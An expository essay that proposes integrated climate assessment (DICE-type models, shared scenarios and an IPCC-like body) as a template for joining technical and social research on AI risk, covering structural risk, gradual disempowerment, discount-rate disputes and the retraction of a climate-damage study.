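# Integrated climate assessment as a model for joining technical and social research on AI risk

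## What would it mean to study AI risk the way climate change is studied?

Integrated climate assessment combines the physical science of the climate with economics and other social sciences, so that governments can weigh the effects of warming against possible responses. Governments need both kinds of research. A physicist can estimate how far a given quantity of greenhouse gas will warm the planet, but the quantity depends on how people farm, travel and generate power, and the harm depends on where they live and how well they can adapt. Since the late 1980s, researchers and governments have built computer models, common scenarios and an international review body so that each field can use the others' results.

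Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar divide. Computer scientists test what AI systems can do and how they fail, while economists, political scientists and sociologists study the firms, states and publics that adopt them. The main argument for combining their work is that neither group can trace one class of harm by itself.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Much of the early writing on AI risk divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a voice to defraud someone. An accident occurs when the system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the machine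 that went wrong.

Their first illustration comes from the First World War. According to one prominent account, which historians still dispute, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This pushed states with mostly defensive aims towards war, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

The equivalent for AI is structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, with no single accident or misuse as its cause. The older categories of accident and misuse are adequate when a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, but a risk is structural if it would stay about the same whoever was in those positions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's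 ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a government that feared for its arsenal would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI weapons.

Social and economic structures also influence AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was clearly an accident, yet career and market pressure did much to cause it. Sorting incidents into three mutually exclusive categories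 therefore works badly. The structural perspective is better understood as a set of questions to ask about any incident, including those with an obvious culprit.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, takes this way of thinking furthest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast it with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes control suddenly. In their account, disempowerment requires only that firms, governments and individuals keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option, without any plot by a machine or sudden jump in capability.

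The argument starts from the claim that large social systems now serve human wants fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is harder to notice, because these systems have always needed people.

The economy's dependence on people is visible in the United States, where consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People produce goods for other people, who can pay because they too work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, people can no longer adapt this way, wages stop being households' main source of money, and what the economy produces depends less on what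 households want. Total output could grow quickly while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay well off but no longer direct much of the economy, from a severe one, in which AI activity outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs.

Culture has had a crude limit on the damage harmful ideas can do, because a belief or practice that ruined a community tended to vanish with it. Once AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and select among them, harmful ideas no longer need a surviving human population to spread, so this limit weakens.

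States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship needs police, who can refuse to obey. A government that could automate its security forces and administration would no longer face that restraint, and it would have strong reasons to automate them, including the fear that rival states will do it first.

The three systems can check one another, since governments regulate markets and public opinion moves governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems can pass on harmful pressure just as readily. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to win favourable policy and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing workers could likewise use the profits to shape law and opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Reducing the harm in one system can also move the problem to another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work,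 the economic harm shrinks, but those people then depend entirely on the goodwill of a state that no longer depends on them.

Most of this is argument from mechanism and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues list indicators for researchers to develop, such as the share of GDP attributable to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they do not estimate how far disempowerment has gone or how fast it would proceed. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of the mechanisms, finds that accounts of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume, sometimes without stating it, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while human influence declines. This criticism is fair, because the later steps may never happen if progress stalls or a political backlash interrupts it. Whether societies would interrupt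 it is a question for social research.

### From a capability to a political effect

The need for more than one discipline in studying AI risk is clearest in one strand of the argument, which begins with something researchers can test in a laboratory and ends with something only a political scientist would know how to study.

1. An AI system becomes able to do a wide range of office work at lower cost than a person.
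2. Competing firms replace staff with it, and the share of national income that goes to wages falls.
3. The government collects less from taxes on wages and more from taxes on the profits of AI.
4. The government has less need of a productive and cooperative citizenry, so it pays a lower price for ignoring citizens, and representation weakens.

The evidence for the last step comes from rentier states, which get more of their revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxing their people. Political scientists have long argued that these governments are less accountable to their citizens, because people who pay little tax engage less in politics and because the state can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. It is much less certain whether an established democracy would also become less accountable if its sources of revenue changed, and no test of an AI model could settle that question.

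The first step also does not determine the last. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps a similar route from general capability through displaced labour to a loss of human autonomy, but also gives political instability as a possible consequence of mass unemployment. The same capability could therefore lead to a quiet decline in representation or a violent upheaval, which call for different policies. Chin also points out that little can be done at the start of the route, because developers and customers want general capability. Most useful interventions would come later, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people who lose work. Chin's map is qualitative and does not assign probabilities to any of its steps.

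Several risk assessment groups have reached the same conclusion from the technical side. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a "context gap" in AI testing and proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability and its ability to cope and adapt. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces chains from a capability, through technical or social states, to a harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what an assessment has to cover (AI systems, humans, institutions, infrastructure and incentives) but acknowledges that a list does not specify how these affect one another. Specifying such relationships is the hard part, and climate researchers have spent more than three decades on it.

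Technical and social researchers need each other's help to study AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join because many of them already study how war, segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily intending them. But to judge whether AI will reveal where submarines are, a scholar of deterrence needs help from people who know what sensors and algorithms can do.

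### Three things that climate research built

Climate researchers faced a causal chain of comparable length. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, warming damages societies, and the damage may lead governments to change that activity. Three different inventions deal with this chain, and people discussing AI sometimes treat them as one.

The first is the integrated assessment model (IAM), a computer model that links human activity, such as the economy and energy use, to a physical system, such as the climate. Some IAMs are small, like DICE, which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided, while others represent energy, land and technology in detail. All of them produce numerical estimates from assumptions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the field, calls these models indispensable for understanding the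 economics of climate change but says they need significant advances in handling uncertainty.

A scenario framework is a set of agreed assumptions about future conditions, such as population, growth and emissions. Separate teams feed these assumptions into their own models so that ecologists' and economists' results are based on the same imagined future. The current version, the scenario matrix, is a grid that combines storylines of social development with levels of warming influence. In a leaflet announcing its fifth assessment, due for completion in 2014, the IPCC advertised a new set of scenarios for use across all its working groups.

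The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research but does none of its own. Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Volunteer experts write its reports, in which they judge what the thousands of papers published each year show, how strongly scientists agree and where the gaps are. Governments approve the outline, nominate authors, review drafts and accept the final report, as the chapter *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes. They also approve the text of each report's Summary for Policymakers in detail.

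Three working groups divide the subject, and the IPCC's *Working Groups / Task Force* page sets out their territory:

- Working Group I covers the physical science: greenhouse gases, temperatures, ice, oceans, climate models and the causes of observed change.
- Working Group II covers the effects on natural and human systems, how vulnerable those systems are, and how people can adapt.
- Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit emissions or remove greenhouse gases from the atmosphere, with the costs, benefits and policy instruments involved.

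The division of work among the IPCC's working groups has changed over time. Working Group III first covered response strategies in general. After the first report, governments asked a new negotiating committee to formulate policy options and directed the group towards economic questions. In the most recent completed round, governments approved the report on physical science in 2021, the other two groups' reports in 2022 and a synthesis of all three in 2023 (IPCC 2023).

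"Copy the climate model" can therefore mean at least three different things. To copy an integrated assessment model (IAM), a research team would need an equation for every link in the chain, including one that relates the source of a government's revenue to how well it represents its citizens. A single university department could attempt that without anyone's permission. The obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and the team could end up with a precise answer based on a guess.

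Copying the scenario framework would require research communities to agree on shared scenarios, but it would not require such an equation. Suppose that AI evaluators, labour economists and political scientists all assumed that half of office work would be automated within ten years under today's tax laws. Each group could work out the consequences with its own methods, and they could then compare results. Uninterrupted progress, which critics say accounts of gradual disempowerment assume without stating, would become one explicit scenario alongside others in which progress slows or stops. The hard part would be choosing the scenarios, because futures left out would probably get less study.

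An assessment body modelled on the IPCC needs governments, money and a literature worth assessing. It could tell ministers what researchers know about AI and political representation, but it could not make up for research that nobody has done. Its link to governments would give it authority but also be a weakness. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of independent models with a central body to synthesise them, but noted that the IPCC's reliance on consensus among governments exposes it to pressure from those that prefer conservative estimates of risk.

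Nearly all the proposals so far are for an assessment body like the IPCC. Canada and France launched one around the end of 2018, and Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues proposed another in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a similar task to a leading machine-learning conference. The idea has opponents, as the title of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* shows. The debate is also partly out of date, since a UN scientific panel on AI and an International AI Safety Report now exist. Suleyman and colleagues would have limited their panel to safety and security and left other issues to other forums, so the tax and representation chain would probably have fallen outside its remit.

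Whether the methods of climate research can be applied to AI risk is a separate question for the models, the scenarios and the assessment body. In each case, the answer depends on how well the original worked for climate, and on whether the links between AI, wages and political power are similar enough to those between emissions, warming and damage for the same tools to represent them.

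## How does an economic climate model turn emissions into a cost, and how much of the answer is assumed?

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the best known of the small models, called cost-benefit IAMs. The Yale economist William Nordhaus built the first version around 1990 and won a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Because DICE has an equation for every link between economic activity, warming and policy, a reader can check which links rest on measurement and which on assumption. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the latest version, DICE-2023, in fifteen main equations.

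### From output to warming

DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes a single good, and it moves forward in steps of five years. Output before any effect of climate change is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where K is capital, L is the labour force and A is productivity. Barrage and Nordhaus take population from United Nations projections and productivity growth from economists' forecasts, so nothing that happens inside the model can alter either.

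Output causes emissions:

E = (σ × Y + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon dioxide (CO2) that the economy emits per dollar of output. It falls by about 1.5% a year at first, regardless of policy. The emissions control rate, μ, is the share of emissions that policy prevents. It is about 5% today, which corresponds to an average world carbon price of $6 a tonne.

The next equations calculate how much of that carbon stays in the air. They divide it among four reservoirs that empty at different speeds, and they account for land and oceans absorbing a smaller share as they fill up. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, 30% of a small pulse of carbon was still in the atmosphere after a century, compared with 70% of a very large one. Earlier versions of DICE left out this decline in absorption.

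Carbon in the air then changes the Earth's energy balance. Climate scientists call this change radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Each doubling of the CO2 concentration adds 3.93 watts. Two equations, one for a fast response and one for a slow one, convert forcing into warming. Barrage and Nordhaus set them so that a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, the IPCC's central estimate.

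Warming becomes a loss of output through the damage function:

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Ω is the share of world output lost, T is the warming in degrees since 1765, and the two ψs are coefficients. The working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets ψ₁ to zero and ψ₂ to 0.003467. The loss at 3 °C is therefore 0.003467 × 3², or 3.1% of output, and at 4.5 °C it is 7.0%.

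What remains for people to use is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

where Λ is the share of output that society spends on cutting emissions. That share equals θ × μ^2.6, and θ, the cost of eliminating emissions completely, falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100. The exponent makes the first cuts cheap: halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, a sixth of the cost of ending them. Barrage and Nordhaus derive these costs from the larger models, known as process-based IAMs. Lower output in one period leaves less to invest for the next, and it also means lower emissions, so the chain closes into a loop.

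### Choosing how much to cut

A computer program then searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare:

W = sum over all periods of U(c) × L × Π

U(c) is the well-being a person gets from consumption c, and it rises more slowly as people get richer. Π is the discount factor, which gives later periods less weight.

Under current policies, DICE-2023 projects warming of 3.6 °C by 2100 and an annual loss of 4.4% of output. On the path with the highest welfare, warming reaches 2.6 °C and the loss is 2.3%. That path requires a world carbon price of $115 a tonne by 2050, while staying below 2 °C requires $200. In present value, the best path is worth about $120 trillion more than current policy, and the 2 °C path about $107 trillion more. The difference between the two paths is less than 0.2% of total wealth in the model, which exceeds $6,600 trillion.

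The model therefore provides much stronger support for cutting emissions than for choosing 2.6 °C of warming over 2 °C. Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the second conclusion. The 2 °C limit passes the cost-benefit test in DICE-2023 if the discount rate is 2%, or if the damage function is three times as steep. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, a 2020 rerun of an older version of DICE with a newer damage function, also put the best target at around 2 °C.

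All these runs assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. The "optimal" path is the one a single, well-informed world government would choose, and the model contains no voters, lobbies or rival states that could block that choice.

### The price of one tonne

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage that one additional tonne of CO2 causes over its lifetime in the atmosphere. A modeller can find it by running the model twice, the second time with slightly more carbon, and discounting the difference in consumption. Governments have used the figure for over a decade to judge regulations. If the social cost is $66 a tonne, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions has a benefit of $66 million, which officials can compare with its cost.

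That $66 is the DICE-2023 estimate for 2020 under current policies. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which introduced a separate model called GIVE in 2022, estimated $185, with a range from $44 to $413, when the US government was using $51. Most of the gap between DICE and GIVE comes from the discount rate. GIVE's headline estimate uses a 2% rate, and DICE-2023 gives $176 at a constant 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus found that several recent models also give similar estimates when they use the same rate. This agreement is less reassuring if the models also omit the same damages, and Barrage and Nordhaus say that damage studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

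The table sets their results for 2020 beside the present value of $1 million of damage a century from now.

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon in DICE-2023 (2019 dollars per tonne) | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $485 | $370,000 |
| 2% | $176 | $138,000 |
| 3% | $87 | $52,000 |
| 4% | $49 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $32 | $7,600 |

### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

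Economists usually build the discount rate from a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits shrink when converted to today's value. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the discount on a person's well-being merely because that person lives later. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η (φ in Barrage and Nordhaus) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. So there are two reasons to discount, impatience and the expectation that our descendants will be richer than we are.

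The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep and early cuts in emissions. Stern used a ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus, whose model at the time recommended a slower start, used a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which give 5.5%. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Two people who agree on every fact about the climate could therefore still differ by a factor of more than 50 over what to pay now to prevent that damage.

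Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's welfare should not count for less because of when they were born, so the only acceptable reason for a positive ρ is the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. A rate of 0.1% a year corresponds to roughly a one in ten chance of extinction within a century. On this view, market interest rates are a poor guide because they reflect what people now alive do with their own money over a few decades, and people not yet born cannot influence them.

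Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should reflect the returns available on other investments. If ordinary capital earns 5.5% and a climate project earns 1.4%, society could leave its descendants better off by investing in that capital and handing them the proceeds. He also thought that a rate near Stern's had consequences few people would accept. In a 2007 review, he imagined a flaw in the climate system that would permanently cut consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200. Under Stern's method, the present generation should give up as much as 56% of one year's consumption to remove it.

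Both arguments have a gap. Future people gain from Nordhaus's alternative investment only if somebody makes it and keeps reinvesting the returns for a century, and no institution guarantees that. Stern's near-zero ρ, applied consistently, would justify far more saving of every kind than any society attempts, so applying it to climate alone is odd.

The positions have since moved closer. In the 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered ρ to 1% and set η at 1.5 to match the fall in market interest rates. The published version instead calculates the discount rate by starting from a safe return of 2% and adding half of a five-point risk premium, assuming that climate investments share about half the risk of the wider economy. This gives 4.5% in the near term and less later on, though Barrage and Nordhaus admit that they have little evidence for using one-half. *Modeling Uncertainty in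 Integrated Assessment Models* reports a 2018 survey of experts that found a median rate of 2%, with wide disagreement.

Better data could improve the estimates of g and of market returns, but it could not settle ρ, which is a judgement about what the living owe to people not yet born. It is therefore sensible to publish results for a range of discount rates, as Barrage and Nordhaus do, so that anyone who uses the results has to choose a rate openly.

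### What the damage function rests on

The damage function is a different kind of problem, because there is a fact of the matter about how much harm 3 °C would do and nobody has observed it. The 3.1% loss in DICE-2023 has three parts:

- 1.6 points come from a synthesis of published damage studies.
- 1.0 point comes from one study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes irreversibly.
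- 0.5 points are what Barrage and Nordhaus call a judgmental adjustment for everything the studies leave out.

About a sixth of the total is therefore an acknowledged guess. Barrage and Nordhaus also assumed that damage in all three parts rises with the square of temperature and in proportion to output. The function does not depend on how fast the warming happens. The 2023 working paper puts a "warning label" on its use at high temperatures because the calibration covers only 1 to 4 °C.

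Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks such warnings do not go far enough. In a 2013 article he argued that damage functions have almost no basis in theory or data. Economic theory does not establish whether losses should rise with the square of temperature, the cube or something else, and no modern economy has experienced several degrees of global warming. Modellers therefore pick a convenient curve and tune it to a few estimates for mild warming. Pindyck concluded that a modeller can obtain almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the inputs, and that the model makes the result look more precise than it is. He wanted a carbon price, and proposed basing it on experts' opinions about the chance of a catastrophe.

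Steve Keen, an economist and long-standing critic of mainstream economics, objects to the underlying estimates. Nordhaus's early work treated about 87% of the American economy as practically immune to climate change, largely because the activity takes place indoors. Keen replies that protecting an office from the weather is not the same as protecting an economy from a changed climate. He also rejects studies that use today's income differences between warm and cold places to forecast the effects of warming. Florida and New York can trade with each other, and both have a stable climate, so their income gap is weak evidence of what happens when the whole planet warms at once. Keen also argues that Nordhaus misread what climate scientists had written about tipping points.

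DICE-2023 addresses some of this criticism. It has a separate allowance for tipping points, and its damage coefficient is almost double that of the 2016 version. But the physical climate did not change comparably in those seven years, so the increase also supports Pindyck's point that the evidence only loosely constrains the damage curve.

The modellers' best defence is that nobody can avoid having a damage function. Pindyck's panel of experts would have them too, though unstated. Any climate policy implies some value for a tonne of carbon, and a government that refuses to estimate one will usually end up using zero. A US appeals court ruled in 2008 that regulators setting fuel-economy standards could not leave out the benefit of lower carbon emissions just because its value was uncertain. Others can also criticise a guess if it is explicit. Keen could identify the 87% because Nordhaus had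 published it, and Barrage and Nordhaus can replace their coefficient with one three times as large, from a review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, and report that the social cost of carbon becomes $124.

This is a good argument for writing the guess down, but a weaker one for putting a precise number into law, because the people who use the number seldom see the assumptions behind it. Barrage and Nordhaus make the more modest claim that simple models are useful for showing how the main trade-offs work, and Pindyck's criticism does not refute that claim.

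### Catastrophic warming

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the average outcome was the wrong thing to study. Extended to 6 °C, the DICE-2023 formula gives a loss of 12.5% of output. Weitzman, writing about an earlier DICE function, thought losses this small were implausible for a planet so different from any that humans have known, and he proposed adding a steeper term that would make the loss at 6 °C 50%. The function gives nearly the same loss at 2 °C with or without this term, so the evidence that exists at around that temperature gives little basis for choosing between the two versions.

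Their consequences for policy differ greatly. A 50% loss is four times as large as a 12.5% loss, but if η is 2 it reduces welfare about seven times as much, because each further dollar lost hurts more as people get poorer. Even a small chance of 6 °C of warming can then matter more than all the damage from warming in the likely range.

Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper that the expected benefit of cutting emissions can be infinite, in which case cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. This can happen if the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the temperature rises (a "fat tail") and the value of an extra dollar grows without bound as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus replied that the result needs both conditions to hold in an extreme form. He also pointed out that societies do not spend unlimited sums on other remote catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, and that governments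 can tighten policy if the early signs are bad. Weitzman, who did not recommend unlimited spending either, wanted to show that the answer depends on assumptions about the tail. The usual runs of DICE hide those assumptions by using a single best estimate.

Later models estimate how tipping points affect the social cost of carbon. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes DSICE, a version of DICE with random shocks. The chance of even one tipping event makes the social cost significantly higher than in DICE, because cutting emissions could prevent or delay the event. In a DSICE study with five tipping points that can trigger one another, the initial social cost rose nearly eightfold. Nordhaus studied only the Greenland ice sheet, modeled its loss without randomness, and found that it added little to the cost. According to the review, his result is consistent with the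 five-point study when the interactions are left out. DICE-2023 represents tipping damage as a smooth curve, so it cannot show one tipping event making another more likely.

### Estimates from weather records

Since Pindyck wrote, economists have tried to replace the guesswork with statistics. The usual method compares a country or region's economic growth in hot years with its growth in cool ones. Its laws and geography hardly change in between, so slower growth in hot years should reflect temperature. This avoids Keen's objection to comparing Florida with New York.

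The method still leaves open how long the harm lasts. A hot year might reduce output by half a percent and be followed by a full recovery, or it might leave the economy half a percent smaller permanently. Persistent warming might instead take half a percentage point off growth every year, leaving the economy about 31% smaller after 75 years than it would otherwise have been. Short records are fairly consistent with all three possibilities, but the resulting forecasts for 2100 are very different.

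Earlier studies used local temperatures, but Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used the global average, which is more closely connected with storms and other extremes. According to *Especialistas em economia alertam*, a Portuguese-language summary of their working paper, a 1 °C rise in global temperature reduces world output by 2 to 3% at first and by 12 to 18% within five or six years. A permanent rise of 1 °C would eventually reduce output per person by more than 20%, and the social cost of carbon would exceed $1,200 a tonne. In DICE-2023, going from 2 °C to 3 °C reduces output by less than 2%. However, using the global average leaves only one temperature series, so the estimates depend on a few decades of yearly figures in which oil shocks, financial crises and many other things also affected the world economy.

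Other recent work points towards higher damage. An October 2026 review by Future Earth and two partner organisations concluded that carbon damages could be up to four times earlier estimates (Down To Earth, *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*). In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published the views of 68 climate scientists, who thought that economic models systematically understate the harm (Common Dreams, *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis*, 2026). Collecting expert views in this way is close to what Pindyck had proposed, but climate scientists know what 3 °C does to ice and rainfall and have no special knowledge of how economies absorb shocks.

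Some economists doubt that any historical record can determine the size of the economic loss from warming. A study reported in ProMarket reaches this conclusion without questioning that warming is real and harmful. Published estimates of the loss range from near zero to about 60% of world output, and the study attributes this range to fragile statistical models.

### The retraction of Kotz, Levermann and Wenz

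The estimate of about 60% came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used data for regions within countries, added rainfall and daily temperature swings to the usual averages, and estimated how long each effect lasted. They projected an income loss of 19% by mid-century, which newspapers reported as $38 trillion a year, and a loss of 62% by 2100 if emissions stayed high.

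Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang tested the result by removing one country at a time from the data, as the Daily Herald describes. In most cases the result changed little, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23% and the loss in 2050 from 19% to 6%, according to The Times of Central Asia. The dataset wrongly showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* traces the error to an incorrect conversion of the figures for 1995 to 1999.

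Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, also criticised Kotz and colleagues for treating regions as independent evidence, when neighbouring regions share the same weather and often the same recession. Counting them separately exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Schötz argued that the results lose their statistical significance after a proper correction.

The authors accepted most of this and changed both the data and the method. Their revised estimate for mid-century was 17%, with a wider margin of error. *Nature* judged the changes "too substantial for a correction" (quoted in Retraction Watch, 2025), and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors answered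 that they had left these correlations out because they weaken with distance. When they retracted the paper, they planned to submit the new version for peer review.

By then, several institutions had used or cited the paper. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, writes scenarios that help its members examine climate risk. NGFS (2024) adopted the paper's damage function in November 2024, seven months after publication. Its projected losses roughly tripled, to 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*. Straight Arrow News' *Retracted climate study sparks calls for policy rollbacks and skeptical journalism* reports that the US Congressional Budget Office had also cited the paper, and The Times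 of Central Asia lists the World Bank among its users. Claims that the OECD and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility relied on it come from an opinion piece in the Western Standard, which is weaker evidence.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field. The institute's researchers made their own projections from different data, without the Uzbek error, and got losses of the same order of magnitude. They see the correction as proof that open science works. They are partly right, since outsiders found the error because they could rerun the analysis. But central banks had been using the damage function for months by then, and one small country's bad data could triple a global estimate for 2100 without anyone noticing that the answer was impossible. If a climate model had predicted three times too much warming, reviewers could have checked it against the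 temperature record.

### Joining a strong module to a weak one

The two halves of an integrated model can contribute very unequal amounts of uncertainty. In DICE, most of the uncertainty about the cost of emissions comes from the economic damage estimate, and it would remain even if the physical response were known exactly. The IPCC considers it likely that a doubling of CO2 warms the planet by between 2.5 and 4 °C. Because damage in DICE rises with the square of temperature, the eventual loss is about 2.6 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. Replacing Barrage and Nordhaus's damage coefficient with Howard and Sterner's nearly triples the loss at any given temperature, and using Bilal and Känzig's estimate raises the cost of an extra degree more than tenfold.

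The physical half is also easier to correct. A team led by Doris Folini compared the climate equations of DICE-2016 with the large models that climate scientists use and found them badly calibrated. The next version of DICE had new climate equations. Economists have no equivalent standard for the damage function, so they can compare it only with other contested estimates.

How tightly modellers join the two halves affects how far an error spreads. When the Kotz paper's damage estimates proved faulty, NGFS (2025) told its members that most of its results for the shift to clean energy were unaffected because they did not use those estimates. The exception was a single "integrated run", in which climate damage fed back into the energy and economic pathways. That run captured a feedback the others missed, but it also carried the faulty estimates into every later calculation.

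A model of the chain from AI capability to political representation would have the same imbalance. Laboratory tests and labour statistics could make its early steps fairly reliable, but there is less evidence for the last step than for the damage function. A more accurate forecast of automation would not improve the equation for that step.

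## How did shared scenarios connect the disciplines, and what did they leave out?

Process-based IAMs avoid most of the problems with damage functions because they do not model climate damage. DICE calculates how much warming is worth preventing, while a process-based model takes a limit chosen by others, such as 2 °C, and calculates a cheap way to stay within it. Braunreiter, van Beek and colleagues (2021), in *Transformative pathways*, complain that critics often neglect this difference, which makes the debate about IAMs confusing.

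Process-based models produce most of the emissions scenarios that climate scientists, economists and ecologists now share. In *Scenarios*, Cointe (2022) counts about 30 integrated assessment models in the IPCC's fifth assessment, most of them from Europe, the United States and Japan.

### From assumptions to a pathway

A team usually builds a scenario in four steps:

1. The modellers enter assumptions about population, economic growth, and the cost and performance of technologies.
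2. The model calculates how much energy and food people will want in each region and decade, and meets that demand from a long menu of power stations, vehicles, crops and forests.
3. The modellers impose a climate target, often as a cap on total emissions.
4. The model raises the price of carbon until emissions fit under the cap, and reports the mix of energy and land use that results.

Suppose coal power costs $50 and emits a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, while a clean alternative costs $80. The model will build coal plants until the carbon price passes $30 a tonne and then switch. Real models compare many technologies at once, as well as land uses, since the same hectare can grow food, fuel crops or trees. Some solve for the whole century at once, which assumes that everyone in the economy knows future prices.

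The model's output shows a cheap way to meet a given target if population and technology are as assumed. It does not show whether any government would take that route. Most of the later disputes are about readers who forgot that the result depends on those assumptions.

### Four generations of IPCC scenarios

Climate modellers needed emissions scenarios to make projections, so the IPCC began by writing its own. An expert group produced the first set, SA90, in 1989. Its four scenarios, some with climate policy and some without, were meant mainly to supply numbers to climate models.

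The IPCC asked for updated emissions scenarios in 1991. The six IS92 scenarios that followed were the first global ones to cover the full range of greenhouse gases, and all six assumed no new climate policy, as the IPCC had requested. Few other emissions scenarios existed at the time, and there was no agreed way to judge them. A 1995 review of the IS92 set proposed criteria for doing so, and Cointe thinks this review may have had more influence than the scenarios themselves.

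The third set came from the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) of 2000. Fifty authors using six models produced 40 scenarios and picked six as markers for general use. They also wrote four storylines, which differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Each set of emissions figures therefore came with a description of the society that produced it. All three working groups used the SRES scenarios as reference points in the third and fourth assessments.

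In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios and asked researchers to do it, with the IPCC only facilitating. The modellers persuaded the IPCC's chair that they could manage the work, and founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to coordinate it. Two of the consortium's three founders had written parts of the SRES report, so the personnel changed less than the procedure. The people involved met almost every other month for several years, and a loose set of modelling groups became a close-knit discipline with its own conference and database.

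The main innovation in the IPCC's fourth generation of scenarios was to separate them into two parts. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe how greenhouse gases build up in the air, and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how societies develop.

### Working in parallel

Under the older procedure, the disciplines worked in sequence. Economists and energy modellers wrote the scenarios, climate modellers ran them, and researchers who study impacts waited for both groups to finish. Each group received results based on ageing assumptions.

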